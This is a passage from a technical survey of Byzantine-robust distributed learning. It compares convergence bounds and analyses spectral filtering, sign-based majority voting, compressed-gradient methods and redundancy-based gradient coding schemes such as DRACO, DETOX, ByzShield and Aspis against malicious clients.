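The δ² term also limits the benefit of more clients. When 10% of clients are Byzantine, training speeds up in proportion to the number of clients only up to about 100 clients. When 5% are Byzantine, the limit is about 400.

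Attackers can be limited to causing delay only if the honest clients share a distribution and keep drawing fresh examples. Training must also use each client's history, since Karimireddy and colleagues prove in Theorem II that methods that ignore it keep a permanent error. The server can keep this history, as in ByzantineSGD, or the clients can keep it by sending momentum. ByzantineSGD also assumes that every honest gradient stays within a fixed distance of the true one.

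### Non-convex losses, and bounds that cover only some methods

For non-convex losses, the goal is to find a point where the gradient has length at most ε. With i.i.d. data and ordinary stochastic gradients, the best rates described so far, ignoring constants and logarithms, are (1/n + δ²)/ε⁴ for SafeguardSGD and (1/n + δ)/ε⁴ for client momentum with a good aggregation rule.

In *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity*, Shi, Peng and colleagues prove a lower bound of order

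κσ²/ε⁴ + σ²/(nε⁴) + 1/ε²,

leaving out the smoothness L and the initial loss gap. Since κ is always larger than δ, this seems to contradict SafeguardSGD's δ². The explanation is that the bound covers only methods in which the server sees nothing but the output of a robust rule, and it assumes the worst rule with coefficient κ. SafeguardSGD examines each client's history, so the bound does not apply to it. The bound also excludes the gradient corrections of the previous section, because it allows clients to add past gradients but not to subtract them.

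A one-dimensional version of the proof shows how weak the assumed rule can be. At the starting point, the true gradient is 2ε. Each honest client averages m examples, so the honest vectors have a spread of about σ²/m. A rule that always returns 0 has a squared error of 4ε², which the definition permits as long as

m ≤ κσ²/(4ε²).

With fewer examples than this, the server's model may never change. No sensible rule would behave this way, so the result is more informative about what the definition guarantees than about the trimmed mean or Krum.

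Shi and colleagues describe their bounds as tight up to logarithmic factors, which is true for non-convex losses but not for strongly convex ones. In the strongly convex case, their own comparison shows a gap that depends on L/μ, the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. The accelerated method's lasting gradient error is √(L/μ) times the lower bound, and the noise terms in its number of gradient computations are (L/μ)^(3/2) times the corresponding terms in the lower bound. For a ratio of 100, these factors are 10 and 1,000. Their non-convex method also works on strongly convex losses and has the smaller lasting error, so the open question is whether one method can combine that error with the accelerated method's faster rate.

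### What high dimension costs

The bounds on κ do not depend on the number of parameters d, but they measure error relative to the total spread of the honest vectors, which usually grows with d. Measuring it relative to the noise in a single direction shows how the error of coordinate-wise rules grows with dimension. Suppose honest gradients have independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 in each coordinate, and a tenth of the clients send huge values in every coordinate. Each coordinate of the median is then off by about 0.14, which over a million coordinates gives a total distance of about 140. The attackers' term in the Gaussian lower bound is only of order 0.1, so the median's error is larger by a factor of about √d.

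In this attack, all the Byzantine vectors are displaced in the same direction, so the received vectors vary far more in that direction than honest ones would. Spectral filtering uses this excess variance to remove them:

1. The server computes the mean and the covariance matrix of the remaining vectors.
2. It finds the direction in which they vary most, which is the top eigenvector of the matrix. If the variance in that direction is no larger than honest vectors could plausibly produce, the server returns the mean.
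3. Otherwise, it scores each vector by its squared distance from the mean along that direction.
4. It removes each vector with a probability equal to its score divided by the highest score, and repeats from step 1.

In the running example with the attacker at (20, −20), the largest variance is about 102. The attacker's score is 607 and the honest scores range from 9 to 26, so the server always removes the attacker and removes each honest vector with probability at most 4%. If all six honest vectors survive, the largest variance falls to 1.1 and the server returns their mean, (1.5, 2). Filtering can discard honest vectors, but when the variance is well above the honest level, most of the total score comes from Byzantine vectors.

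Attackers that remain can shift the mean by only a limited amount. Suppose they make up a fraction δ of the vectors and lie at an average distance a from the honest mean in some direction. They shift the overall mean by δa, but they also add at least δ(1 − δ)a² to the variance in that direction. Let v be the honest vectors' largest standard deviation in any direction. If the server accepts only variances up to a constant times v², then a is at most of order v/√δ, and the shift is at most of order √δ·v.

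This is the best possible order if the server knows only that the honest variance is bounded. Suppose 1% of the received values are 10 and the rest are 0. The tens could come from attackers, or they could be rare honest values from a distribution with mean 0.1 and variance of about 1.

The result is often called dimension-free, but v can itself depend on d when there are fewer clients than parameters. A hundred vectors vary around their mean in at most 99 directions. If they have a million coordinates, each with a standard deviation of 1, the variance in some direction must be at least 1,000,000/99, so v is at least about 100 instead of 1. With a tenth of the clients Byzantine, √δ·v is then about 32. The sampling error of the honest mean is about 100, which is larger than this but smaller than the coordinate-wise median's error of 140.

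### Making spectral filtering practical

Allouah and colleagues contrast the running time of their mixing method, which is linear in d, with that of spectral methods, but the contrast is fair only if the server builds the full covariance matrix. For a million parameters, that matrix has 10¹² entries and takes up about 4 TB at 32-bit precision. The server can avoid building it because the directions of interest are combinations of the n received vectors. It can compute the n² inner products between these vectors once, in O(n²d) time, and then filter using an n × n matrix. Krum's running time is of the same order.

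Shortcuts that reduce computation weaken the protection. If the server splits a million coordinates into 1,000 equal blocks and filters each block separately, attackers can cause an error of order √δ times the directional noise in every block, which can make the total error about 32 times as large as the error in one block. If the server filters on a random sample of 1,000 coordinates, it would miss an attack on a single coordinate 99.9% of the time.

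In *High Dimensional Distributed Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers*, Zhao and Wan adapt the filter to cases where most clients may be Byzantine. Their server also holds a small set of clean data. It filters until only a few directions still have suspiciously high variance, then uses the clean data for those directions and the remaining clients' vectors for all others. The server therefore needs the clean data to determine only a few numbers, not all d. The clean data must also stay secret, because an attacker who knew their mean could reflect half of the honest vectors through it, creating two symmetrical clusters that the server could not tell apart using the clean data.

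Zhao and Wan also list faster estimators from statistics, designed for data that are mostly corrupted. One, SIFT, takes little longer than a principal component analysis, and another runs in linear time. These estimators return a list of candidate means, so the server still needs some clean data to choose among them.

### Lower and upper bounds compared

The table omits constants and logarithms except in the first two rows, and sets L, D and the initial loss gap to 1. In the row for non-convex losses and any method, the δ² term in the lower bound comes from the strongly convex case, which is a special case of the non-convex case.

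| Problem | Lower bound | Upper bound | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| κ of one aggregation | f/(n−2f) | 6f(n−f)/(n−2f)², trimmed mean | Factor of 8 for n = 20, f = 4 |
| Lasting squared gradient, heterogeneity ζ² | f/(n−2f) · ζ² | 4κζ² | Factor of 32 for the trimmed mean, n = 20, f = 4 |
| Lasting squared gradient, (G, B) | f/(n−(2+B²)f) · G² | κG²/(1−κB²) | Depends on how close κ is to its floor |
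| Distance to the mean, s Gaussian examples per client | δ/√s + √(d/(ns)) | δd/√s + d/√(ns), trimmed mean | d in the first term, √d in the second |
| The same | The same | √δ/√s + √(d/(ns)), spectral filtering | 1/√δ in the first term |
| Rounds, convex loss, i.i.d. data | (1/n + δ²)σ²/ε² | The same plus 1/ε, ByzantineSGD | Only the smaller term |
| Rounds, non-convex loss, i.i.d. data, any method | σ²/(nε⁴) + δ²σ²/ε² | (1/n + δ²)σ²/ε⁴, SafeguardSGD | 1/ε² in the attackers' term |
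| Rounds, non-convex loss, worst rule with coefficient κ | (κ + 1/n)σ²/ε⁴ + 1/ε² | The same | None |
| Lasting gradient length, strongly convex loss, worst rule with coefficient κ | √κ · ζ | √(L/μ) · √κ · ζ, accelerated method | √(L/μ) |

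## Voting on signs and aggregating compressed gradients

In most of the methods so far, every client sends a full-precision number for each parameter. At 32 bits per number, a model with a million parameters requires 4 MB per client per round. Clients can compress their vectors to send far less, but this changes how much honest clients' vectors differ from one another, and therefore how well attackers can hide their own vectors among them.

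### One bit per parameter

Bernstein, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *signSGD with Majority Vote is Communication Efficient And Fault Tolerant*, reduced each number to its sign:

1. Each client computes its gradient and sends only the sign of each coordinate.
2. For each coordinate, the server counts the signs and broadcasts the majority.
3. Every parameter moves by the same fixed amount, the learning rate, in the direction opposite to the majority sign.

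Messages in both directions take one bit per parameter, which is 32 times less than before, or 125 KB for a million parameters.

In the running example, the attacker's −20 in the second coordinate counts as one negative vote against six positive ones, as would any other negative number. The majority is positive in both coordinates, so the server lowers both parameters by the same amount. The direction of this step is within about 8 degrees of the step from the honest mean. But small numbers count as much as large ones, so an attacker's negative vote cancels the vote of an honest client whose gradient is 3.

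If n is odd and no gradient entry is zero, the majority sign is the sign of the coordinate-wise median. The vote therefore shares the median's bias under skewed noise.

### The original guarantee and its weak attacker

Bernstein and colleagues assume that the noise in each coordinate is symmetric and has a single peak. An honest client then votes correctly with a probability p above one half whenever the gradient is nonzero, however small. For example, if the gradient in some coordinate is a tenth of the noise's standard deviation, the client votes wrongly at most 47% of the time. Bernstein and colleagues measured the gradients of three randomly chosen weights in a network trained on CIFAR-10, and the distributions were close to symmetric with a single peak.

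Their theorem covers T rounds in which each client uses batches of T examples. For any Byzantine fraction δ below one half,

(average over rounds of E‖∇Q‖₁)² ≤ (4/T) · [ ‖σ‖₁/((1−2δ)√n) + √(‖L‖₁·(Q(θ₀) − Q*)) ]².

Here ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's coordinates, and σ and L contain each coordinate's noise and smoothness constants. The average gradient shrinks as 1/√T, but a run of 1,000 rounds requires each client to process 1,000 examples per round.

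The attackers in this theorem are weaker than Byzantine clients. Each may multiply its gradient by any numbers, but must choose them before seeing it. An attacker can therefore reverse its vote, but the reversed vote is wrong only when the original was right. The expected share of correct votes is (1 − δ)p + δ(1 − p), which is above one half whenever δ is below one half.

### The strongest attack on the vote

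Mengoli, Moll and colleagues (2025), in *On the Byzantine Fault Tolerance of signSGD with Majority Vote*, consider attackers that know the true gradient and collude. Their strongest attack is for all of them to send the wrong sign in every coordinate. They can do nothing worse in a single round, because each message contains only one bit per coordinate. All the correct votes now come from honest clients, who supply an expected share of (1 − δ)p. This exceeds one half only if

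δ < 1 − 1/(2p).

| Probability p that an honest vote is correct | Byzantine fraction must be below |
|---|---|
| 0.54 | 7% |
| 0.60 | 17% |
| 0.75 | 33% |
| 0.90 | 44% |
| 1.00 | 50% |

The first row corresponds to Gaussian noise ten times as large as the gradient. As a parameter's gradient approaches zero, p approaches one half and the tolerated fraction approaches zero, so the vote has much the same problem near stationary points as Krum. Larger batches raise p. The convergence theorem again assumes batches of T examples and a fixed p, and gives an average gradient of order 1/√T. Its noise term grows without limit as δ approaches 1 − 1/(2p), whereas in the original theorem this happens only as δ approaches one half.

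Training withstood more attackers with larger batches in experiments by Mengoli and colleagues, who trained a network on MNIST with 27 clients. The attackers held their own vote to estimate the true signs, then all sent the opposite. With batches of 64, training failed when more than a third of clients were attackers. With batches of 256 it failed at 48%, and with batches of 512 it succeeded even at 48%. Each result comes from a single run.

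Bernstein and colleagues tested the weaker attack on ImageNet with seven machines. The network still learned when three machines reversed their signs, although training was slightly unstable until the researchers lowered the learning rate. Without attackers, voting cut training time by about 25% relative to ordinary distributed SGD but slightly lowered test accuracy. The time saving was much smaller than the 32-fold reduction in data sent, partly because computing the gradients took as long as before.

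### When honest clients vote the wrong way

Suppose three honest clients have gradients of −1, −1 and 5 for some parameter. The mean is 1, so the server should lower the parameter. But the vote is two to one for a negative gradient, so the server raises it.

More voters can make this worse. If each client independently draws −1 with probability 2/3 and 5 with probability 1/3, the true gradient is still 1, but the majority vote of 27 honest clients is negative in 96% of rounds. Bernstein and colleagues give a similar example to show why they need the noise to be symmetric.

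Larger batches make the noise more symmetric. A client that averages three draws votes the wrong way 30% of the time instead of 67%, but does three times as much computation. Client momentum only requires memory for one more vector. With β = 0.9, it reduces wrong votes to about 6% if the gradient changes slowly. Bernstein and colleagues used momentum in their ImageNet experiments, but their theorem for training with attackers does not cover it. Neither remedy helps if differences in the clients' data make the three clients send −1, −1 and 5 in every round.

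Adding noise can help in that case. Suppose each client adds a random number between −5 and 5 before taking the sign. The client with 5 still always votes positive, while each client with −1 does so 40% of the time. The majority is then positive in 64% of rounds. With many clients in the same proportions, it is nearly always positive, because the expected vote is proportional to the mean. But the noise also narrows the majority. Honest votes are correct only 60% of the time on average, so by the formula above, attackers can overturn the result once they make up 17% of clients. Covering larger gradients requires more noise, which lowers this limit further.

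With error feedback, a client remembers what its last message left out and adds it to the next gradient. Suppose one client has gradients of −1, −1 and 5 in successive rounds, and each sign stands for 3 units:

| Gradient | Gradient plus remainder | Sent | New remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −3 | 2 |
| −1 | 1 | +3 | −2 |
| 5 | 3 | +3 | 0 |

The messages add up to 3, the same total as the gradients, whereas the plain signs would have been two minuses and a plus. Each client must store an extra vector, and the server must average the messages, because a majority vote would discard their sizes again. If clients may also choose how many units a sign stands for, an attacker can choose an enormous number, so the server again needs a robust aggregation rule.

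### How compression hides attackers

Other methods round each number at random to one of a few allowed values (quantization) or send only some of the coordinates (sparsification). Random sparsification sends K of the d coordinates, chosen at random and multiplied by d/K so that the message equals the gradient on average. The compression noise then has a variance of ω times the gradient's squared length, where ω = d/K − 1. Sending the K largest coordinates usually loses less information, but the message is biased because the server never receives coordinates that always stay small.

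Suppose all honest clients have the same gradient, (1.5, 2), and each sends one random coordinate, doubled. The server receives copies of (3, 0) and (0, 4). Without compression, the honest vectors would be identical, so any rule with a finite κ would return the exact gradient. With compression, their expected squared distance from the true gradient is 6.25, equal to the gradient's squared length. If clients instead send a tenth of the coordinates, scaled up tenfold, the expected squared distance is nine times the squared length, and attackers can move the aggregate much further from the true gradient.

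Coordinate-wise rules can fail even without attackers. If 20 clients each send a random tenth of the coordinates, the chance that at least half of them send a given coordinate is about seven in a million. The median is therefore zero almost everywhere, and training stops.

### Compressing changes instead of gradients

Clients can reduce this noise by compressing only the change in their gradients, as in Byz-VR-MARINA. As in the earlier clipping example, suppose the gradient has length 2.5 and one step changes it by at most 0.25. If clients send a tenth of the coordinates, the compression noise has a variance of at most 9 × 0.25² ≈ 0.56, compared with 9 × 2.5² ≈ 56 for compressing the gradient itself. The noise vanishes as the steps shrink. A missing coordinate means "no change" instead of "zero", so a median that returns mostly zeros does little harm when gradients change slowly. Gorbunov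 and colleagues point out that the server can also exclude any client that sends more than K coordinates.

Byz-DASHA-PAGE, by Rammal and colleagues, avoids sending the occasional uncompressed gradients that Byz-VR-MARINA needs. Each client tracks the difference between its own gradient estimate and the server's copy of it, and includes a fraction of this difference in every compressed message. The client must still occasionally compute a full gradient.

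Both methods require compression that is correct on average, which rules out sending only the largest coordinates. Rammal and colleagues' Byz-EF21 allows this with a newer form of error feedback. The client and the server both keep an estimate of the client's gradient. The client sends the compressed difference between its gradient and this estimate, and both add the message to the estimate. For example, if the gradient stays at (3, 2, 1) and each message contains one coordinate, an estimate that starts at zero becomes (3, 0, 0), then (3, 2, 0), then (3, 2, 1). Without error feedback, the client would send (3, 0, 0) every time. The server applies the robust rule to the estimates, which, unlike the messages, are not sparse. It has to store one estimate per client, which takes 4 GB for 1,000 clients and a million parameters.

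Byz-EF21 computes full gradients in every round. *Byzantine-Robust and Communication-Efficient Distributed Learning via Compressed Momentum Filtering* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces Byz-EF21-SGDM, which replaces these gradients with client momentum so that clients can use batches of any size.

The table compares the methods for a model with a million parameters when clients send a tenth of the coordinates. Each client has 1,000 examples, and methods that use batches take 10 examples per batch. The upload figures assume that the server can work out randomly chosen positions from a shared seed, while each of the largest coordinates needs 20 extra bits for its position. The third column gives the part of the number of rounds needed to reach a gradient of length ε that depends on attackers, leaving out constants and smoothness.

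| Method | Average upload per round | Rounds due to attackers | Order of the lasting squared gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byz-VR-MARINA | 436 KB | 316·√κ/ε² | 100·κζ² |
| Byz-DASHA-PAGE | 400 KB | 12·√κ/ε² | κζ² |
| Byz-EF21 | 650 KB | 10·√κ/ε² | (κ + √κ)·ζ² |
| Byz-EF21-SGDM | 650 KB | κσ²/ε⁴ | κζ² |

Byz-EF21's lasting error is much larger than κζ² when attackers are rare, because √κ is then much larger than κ. Byz-EF21-SGDM needs more rounds for small ε, but each round takes less computation. The amount of compression affects only the smaller terms in its bound, so in theory, sending only a tenth of the coordinates barely increases the number of rounds at high accuracy.

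### Results with compressed messages

Rammal and colleagues tested logistic regression with 16 clients, 3 of them Byzantine, using the coordinate-wise median with bucketing. When clients sent a random tenth of the coordinates, Byz-DASHA-PAGE converged faster than Byz-VR-MARINA and to a better solution under all four main attacks. On one dataset, the theory allowed Byz-DASHA-PAGE a learning rate 30 times as high as Byz-VR-MARINA's. Sending the largest coordinates had no consistent advantage over sending random ones. Byz-EF21 performed better than Byz-DASHA-PAGE under three attacks on one dataset but worse under every attack on another.

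Liu and colleagues used Byz-EF21-SGDM to train a convolutional network to recognise handwritten characters. Clients sent only the largest tenth of the coordinates. Nine of the 20 clients were Byzantine, which is close to the most that any rule can tolerate. The table shows test accuracy in per cent, with nearest-neighbour mixing applied before each aggregation rule.

| Rule | No attack | Sign flipping | Inner product manipulation | Label flipping | ALIE |
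|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric median | 80.4 | 77.5 | 77.8 | 78.0 | 70.8 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.1 | 76.1 | 74.9 | 75.6 | 70.3 |
| Trimmed mean | 80.3 | 75.8 | 74.7 | 75.5 | 70.3 |

ALIE was the most damaging attack, with a loss of about ten points for every rule. The method also beat Byz-VR-MARINA under sign flipping and label flipping. However, Byz-VR-MARINA used a different compressor, which sent random coordinates, so the comparison does not separate the effect of momentum from that of the compressor.

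Li, Liu and Yi (2026) introduce Byz-DM21 in *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication via Double Momentum*. Each client keeps a running average of its momentum and compresses the changes in that average. When each new gradient has little weight, this second round of averaging roughly halves the variance left by ordinary momentum. Li and colleagues say that, without attackers, the method keeps the usual speed-up from adding clients, but their theorem contains a noise term that does not shrink as clients are added. A variant, Byz-VR-DM21, adds momentum-based variance reduction, which lowers the number of rounds from order 1/ε⁴ to 1/ε³. In logistic regression with 8 Byzantine clients among 20, both versions converged faster than Byz-VR-MARINA and Byz-EF21-SGDM.

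Thomsen, Taylor and Dieuleveut (2026) write in *A Tight Theory of Error Feedback Algorithms in Distributed Optimization* that it was unclear which form of error feedback is best, even for training without attackers. They derive the best step sizes and exact convergence guarantees for the classic method and for EF21, on which Byz-EF21 is based.

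## Redundant computation and gradient coding

Robust aggregation rules estimate the honest mean, usually with some error. A server that owns the training data can avoid this error by giving the same examples to several clients and comparing the gradients they return. Honest clients with the same parameters and examples compute the same gradient, so any difference reveals a fault. With enough copies, the server recovers exactly the gradient it would have used without attackers, so training produces the same model. Existing convergence proofs therefore apply unchanged, regardless of the noise, loss or optimiser.

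This approach grew out of gradient coding, in which the server assigns overlapping work to clients so that it can reconstruct the full gradient without waiting for slow ones. *Binary Cyclic Gradient Coding* (2026) is a recent example. If at most f clients are slow, assigning each piece of work to f + 1 clients is enough, because at least one of them will respond in time. Dishonest clients are harder to handle because the server does not know which answers are false.

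### DRACO's majority votes

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *DRACO*, adapted gradient coding to dishonest clients. With n = 15 and f = 2, their repetition scheme works as follows:

1. The server divides the clients into three groups of five and the batch into three parts.
2. All five clients in a group compute the gradient on the same part.
3. In each group, the server keeps the vector that the majority sent.
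4. The server adds up the three winning vectors.

Even if both attackers are in the same group, three honest clients outvote them. Suppose the correct gradient for that group is (1, 2) and both attackers send (1.1, 2). An error this small could influence a median, but here it has no effect, because three clients sent exactly (1, 2). (The paper's text describes 2f + 1 groups, which would mean five groups of three, and two attackers could then win a vote. Its formulas use groups of 2f + 1 clients, as here.)

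The cost is extra computation. Each client processes a third of the batch instead of a fifteenth, which is five times as much work.

No scheme that relies only on the clients' answers can guarantee exact recovery with fewer than 2f + 1 copies of each gradient. Suppose only four clients compute the gradient of some example, which is either 1 or −1, and two of them are Byzantine. If two clients act as if the gradient were 1 and the other two as if it were −1, either pair could be the Byzantine one, so the server cannot tell which value is correct. Chen and colleagues prove that the bound holds however the clients encode their results.

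This requirement limits how much a large cluster can speed up training. If 10% of clients are Byzantine, 100 clients need 21 copies of each example and 1,000 clients need 201. In both cases, the cluster processes only about five times as many different examples as a single client could in the same time. If seven of 15 clients are Byzantine, every client must process the entire batch.

### The cyclic code

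The repetition scheme can divide the clients evenly into groups of 2f + 1 only if n is a multiple of that number. DRACO's cyclic code does not have this restriction. The server divides the batch into n parts, arranges them in a circle and gives each client 2f + 1 consecutive parts. With f = 2, the first client gets parts 1 to 5, the second gets parts 2 to 6, and so on.

Each client sends a single weighted sum of its gradients, using complex numbers as weights. The weights come from the discrete Fourier transform and ensure that 2f particular combinations of the clients' messages equal zero if every client is honest. False messages make some of these combinations nonzero, and the server uses the resulting values to identify the clients that sent them. It discards those clients' messages and reconstructs the full gradient from the rest. To save time, the server looks for attackers using one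 random combination of each message's coordinates, which identifies them with probability 1.

In both schemes, a client sends one vector per round, as in ordinary training. Encoding takes O((2f + 1)d) time per client. Decoding takes O(nd) time on the server, the same order as averaging. For the cyclic code, this decoding bound assumes that d is much larger than n.

### DRACO against the geometric median

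Chen and colleagues tested DRACO with 45 clients. In each round, one, three or five randomly chosen clients attacked by sending either −100 times their gradient or a constant vector. When training an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 under the first attack, DRACO's repetition scheme reached 88% accuracy about four to five times as fast as the geometric median. DRACO also reached 90%, which the geometric median never did.

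The table shows the average time per round, in seconds, for a larger, 152-layer network with five attackers sending constant vectors.

| Method | Computing gradients | Communication | Encoding, decoding or aggregating | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 1.6 | 28.0 | 0.1 | 30 |
| Geometric median | 1.7 | 39.7 | 212.3 | 254 |
| DRACO, repetition | 20.8 | 39.4 | 8.0 | 68 |
| DRACO, cyclic | 23.1 | 39.4 | 12.6 | 75 |

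DRACO's speed advantage here comes entirely from the 212 seconds the server spent computing the geometric median. That delay seems avoidable, since Weiszfeld's method needs only a few weighted averages and a plain average took 0.1 seconds. A faster implementation would probably have made the geometric median quicker per round than DRACO. The difference in accuracy is better evidence for DRACO, since it does not depend on how fast the server computes the median.

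Damaskinos and colleagues object that making clients repeat each other's work defeats the purpose of distributing it. They report that their system, which uses Multi-Krum and Bulyan, processed more data per second and converged faster than DRACO.

### DETOX: small groups and a robust rule

*Coded Robust Aggregation for Distributed Learning under Byzantine Attacks* (2025) argues that exact recovery still requires too much redundancy, and that an approximate gradient may be good enough for training. *DETOX* (Rajput, Charles and colleagues, 2019) is an earlier compromise that uses small groups, typically of three clients, and tolerates attackers winning some votes. The server combines the results of the votes with a robust rule, such as the median of group averages.

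With 15 clients in groups of three, the server gets five votes. Two attackers can corrupt a vote only if they are in the same group. If the server forms the groups at random, this happens with probability 1/7, so on average about 3% of votes are corrupt. But an attacker who can choose which machines to take over will pick two in the same group and corrupt 20% of the votes, which is worse than the 13% of vectors that two attackers control without redundancy.

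Rajput and colleagues assume random placement and prove that if the number of copies grows with the logarithm of f, the number of corrupt votes stays below a constant with high probability. The proof holds only if at most one client in 80 is Byzantine. With five attackers, these conditions require at least nine copies and 400 clients.

The DETOX experiments used three copies of each gradient and 45 clients, five of them Byzantine, so the theorem does not cover them. Under the attack from *A Little Is Enough*, DETOX raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 43.7% to 86.2% with the median, from 45.2% to 80.3% with Multi-Krum and from 42.6% to 76.8% with Bulyan. But each client computed 96 gradients per round with DETOX and 32 without it. The plain rules would probably also have done better with the larger batches, so the comparison overstates the benefit of voting.

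Random placement is a reasonable assumption if the attacker controls a fixed set of machines and the server draws the groups afterwards. But DETOX keeps the same groups throughout training, so in the example with 15 clients, an unlucky draw would let two attackers control a fifth of the votes in every round. If the server drew new groups each round, an unlucky draw would affect only that round.

### ByzShield and Aspis: harder votes to win

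*ByzShield* (Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy, 2020) assumes that the attacker knows the assignment and chooses the worst possible set of clients, which may change every round. DRACO's guarantee also covers any placement of attackers, because f attackers are a minority even if they are all in the same group of 2f + 1. Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy write that DRACO, like DETOX, considers only randomly placed attackers, which describes DRACO's experiments but not its guarantee.

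ByzShield limits the damage by limiting how much work any two clients share. With 15 clients and three copies of each part, the server splits the batch into 25 parts and gives each client five. It arranges the parts in a five-by-five grid and assigns them using three Latin squares, which are grids where each symbol appears once in every row and column. Each symbol in each square marks the five parts that go to one client. The squares are chosen so that any two clients share at most one part. For example, one client gets parts 0, 9, 13, 17 and 21 and another gets 0, 8, 11, 19 and 22, so they share only part 0. Two attackers can therefore corrupt at most one of the 25 votes.

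*Aspis* (Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy, 2021) also tries to identify the attackers. The server creates one part for every trio of clients. With 15 clients, this makes 455 parts, and any two clients share 13 of them. The server links two clients if they agree on all 13, then looks for the largest set of clients that are all linked to one another. Honest clients always agree, so they are all linked. Attackers who falsify everything disagree with every honest client and end up outside the set.

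The best attack is more selective. The f attackers pick f honest clients as victims and send false gradients only for parts that they share with these victims or hold entirely among themselves, and they agree with all the other honest clients. This creates two equally large linked sets, one with the attackers and one with the victims. The server cannot determine which is honest, so it uses majority votes and a coordinate-wise median instead. Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy prove that attackers can corrupt at most half of the parts assigned to trios among these 2f clients. For f = 2, that is two parts out of 455.

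The table compares the percentage of corrupt votes for 15 clients. The row without redundancy gives the percentage of corrupt vectors. The figures for DETOX with random placement are averages, and the others are worst cases.

| Method | Copies | Placement of attackers | f = 2 | f = 4 | f = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No redundancy | 1 | Any | 13% | 27% | 40% |
| DETOX | 3 | Random | 3% | 15% | 34% |
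| DETOX | 3 | Chosen | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| ByzShield | 3 | Chosen | 4% | 20% | 48% |
| Aspis | 3 | Chosen | 0.4% | 6% | 24% |
| DRACO | 2f + 1 | Any | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With six attackers, ByzShield is worse than no redundancy. Aspis does better but needs much more communication. All three methods with three copies require the same amount of gradient computation, but a client sends one vector per round in DETOX, five in ByzShield and 91 in Aspis. For a model with a million parameters, 91 vectors take up 364 MB. Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy therefore recommend Aspis mainly for small models.

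In CIFAR-10 tests with 15 clients, Aspis improved accuracy by at least 35% on average over the plain median and DETOX under the attack from *A Little Is Enough*. The attackers were placed as harmfully as possible for each method. In another test with 25 clients, nine of them Byzantine, DETOX lost 60% of its votes and its accuracy stayed at 10%, no better than guessing.

### Recomputing only when answers differ

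Detecting a false answer takes fewer copies than correcting it. If f + 1 clients compute the same gradient, at least one is honest, so any false answer causes a disagreement. Gupta and Vaidya (2019), in *Randomized Reactive Redundancy for Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Parallelized Learning*, have the server start with f + 1 copies and request f more only if the answers differ. A majority vote over all 2f + 1 answers then gives the correct gradient and identifies the clients that sent false ones. The server removes those clients, so it needs the extra copies in at most f rounds. With f = 2, most rounds need no more than three copies, compared with DRACO's five.

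Clients can also send coded sums instead of separate gradients. In an example by Gupta and Vaidya, three clients, at most one of them Byzantine, each compute two of the gradients g₁, g₂ and g₃. They send

c₁ = g₁ + 2g₂, c₂ = −g₂ + g₃, c₃ = −g₁ − 2g₃.

The server can calculate the total g₁ + g₂ + g₃ from any two messages, as c₁ + c₂, −(c₂ + c₃) or (c₁ − c₃)/2. If the gradients are 1, 2 and 3, the messages are 5, 1 and −7, and all three formulas give 6. If the third client sends −9 instead, they give 6, 8 and 7. This mismatch shows that at least one client sent an incorrect message, but not which one, so the server has each client compute the gradient it was missing and report what the other two should have sent.

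Random checks make the average cost even lower. In most rounds, the server uses no redundancy and takes the plain average. With probability q, it checks the gradients after they arrive, so attackers cannot know in advance which rounds are safe. The expected share of computed gradients that the server uses in updates is at least

1 − q·2f/(2f + 1).

With f = 2 and q = 5%, this is 96%, compared with 20% for DRACO. An attacker who cheats in a fraction p of rounds escapes detection for t rounds with probability at most (1 − qp)ᵗ. Over 100 rounds, this bound is 0.6% for an attacker who always cheats and 61% for one who cheats in a tenth of rounds.

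Attackers can damage the model before the server detects them. If the server checks 5% of rounds, a client that attacks every round corrupts 19 updates on average before it is caught, and a single enormous vector could ruin the model. Gupta and Vaidya argue that training recovers from any starting point once the attackers are gone. This is plausible for convex losses, but a neural network can get stuck in a poor region. The server could save the model at each check that finds no attack and return to the last saved copy after finding an attacker. The scheme also assumes that the same clients stay Byzantine throughout.

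### Letting the server check the answers itself

In *Byzantine-Resilient Gradient Coding through Local Gradient Computations*, Hofmeister, Maßny and colleagues (2024) settle disagreements by having the server compute a few gradients itself. They prove that f + 1 copies are then enough for exact recovery, and that the server computes at most f gradients per round. Extra copies reduce the server's work. For f = 2, it computes at most two gradients with three copies, one with four and none with five.

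A game illustrates the method. Alice, Bob and Carol know eight numbers in sealed envelopes, and two of the three are liars. Dan wants the sum of the numbers. He asks each player for the total and picks two who disagree. They must also disagree about the sum of the first four numbers or the last four, so he keeps halving the range until he reaches a single number they disagree on. Opening that envelope exposes at least one liar. Dan never needs to open more than two envelopes, and he asks at most 14 questions instead of 24.

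The liars are a majority here, so no method could find the truth by comparing answers alone. Dan succeeds because he can look up the truth, just as the server can compute any gradient from its own copy of the data. *Interactive Byzantine-Resilient Gradient Coding for General Data Assignments* (2024) extends the approach to clients that are not divided into separate groups.

### Control of the data

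All these methods require the server to decide who processes which examples. That is impossible in federated learning, where no other client has the data needed to repeat a phone's computation. Copying the data to 2f other phones would allow comparison, but the data would no longer be private. Rajput and colleagues say that DETOX is not yet suitable for federated learning for this reason, and Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy say the same of Aspis and the methods they compare it with. Newer work has the same restriction. In *Byzantine-Robust and Communication-Efficient Distributed Training* (2026), the server allocates overlapping sets of data before training begins, a setup the paper contrasts with federated learning.

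When the server controls the data, redundancy removes the problem of heterogeneity, because the server compares only gradients computed on the same examples. However, it does not protect against poisoned data. If an example has a false label, every honest client computes the same harmful gradient, and that gradient wins the vote.

### When honest answers do not match

Majority voting also requires honest clients to return identical numbers. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions affects the result. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Different processors and software libraries add numbers in different orders, so two honest clients can disagree in the last digits of a gradient. Clients must also use the same random choices, for example when they crop or flip training images.

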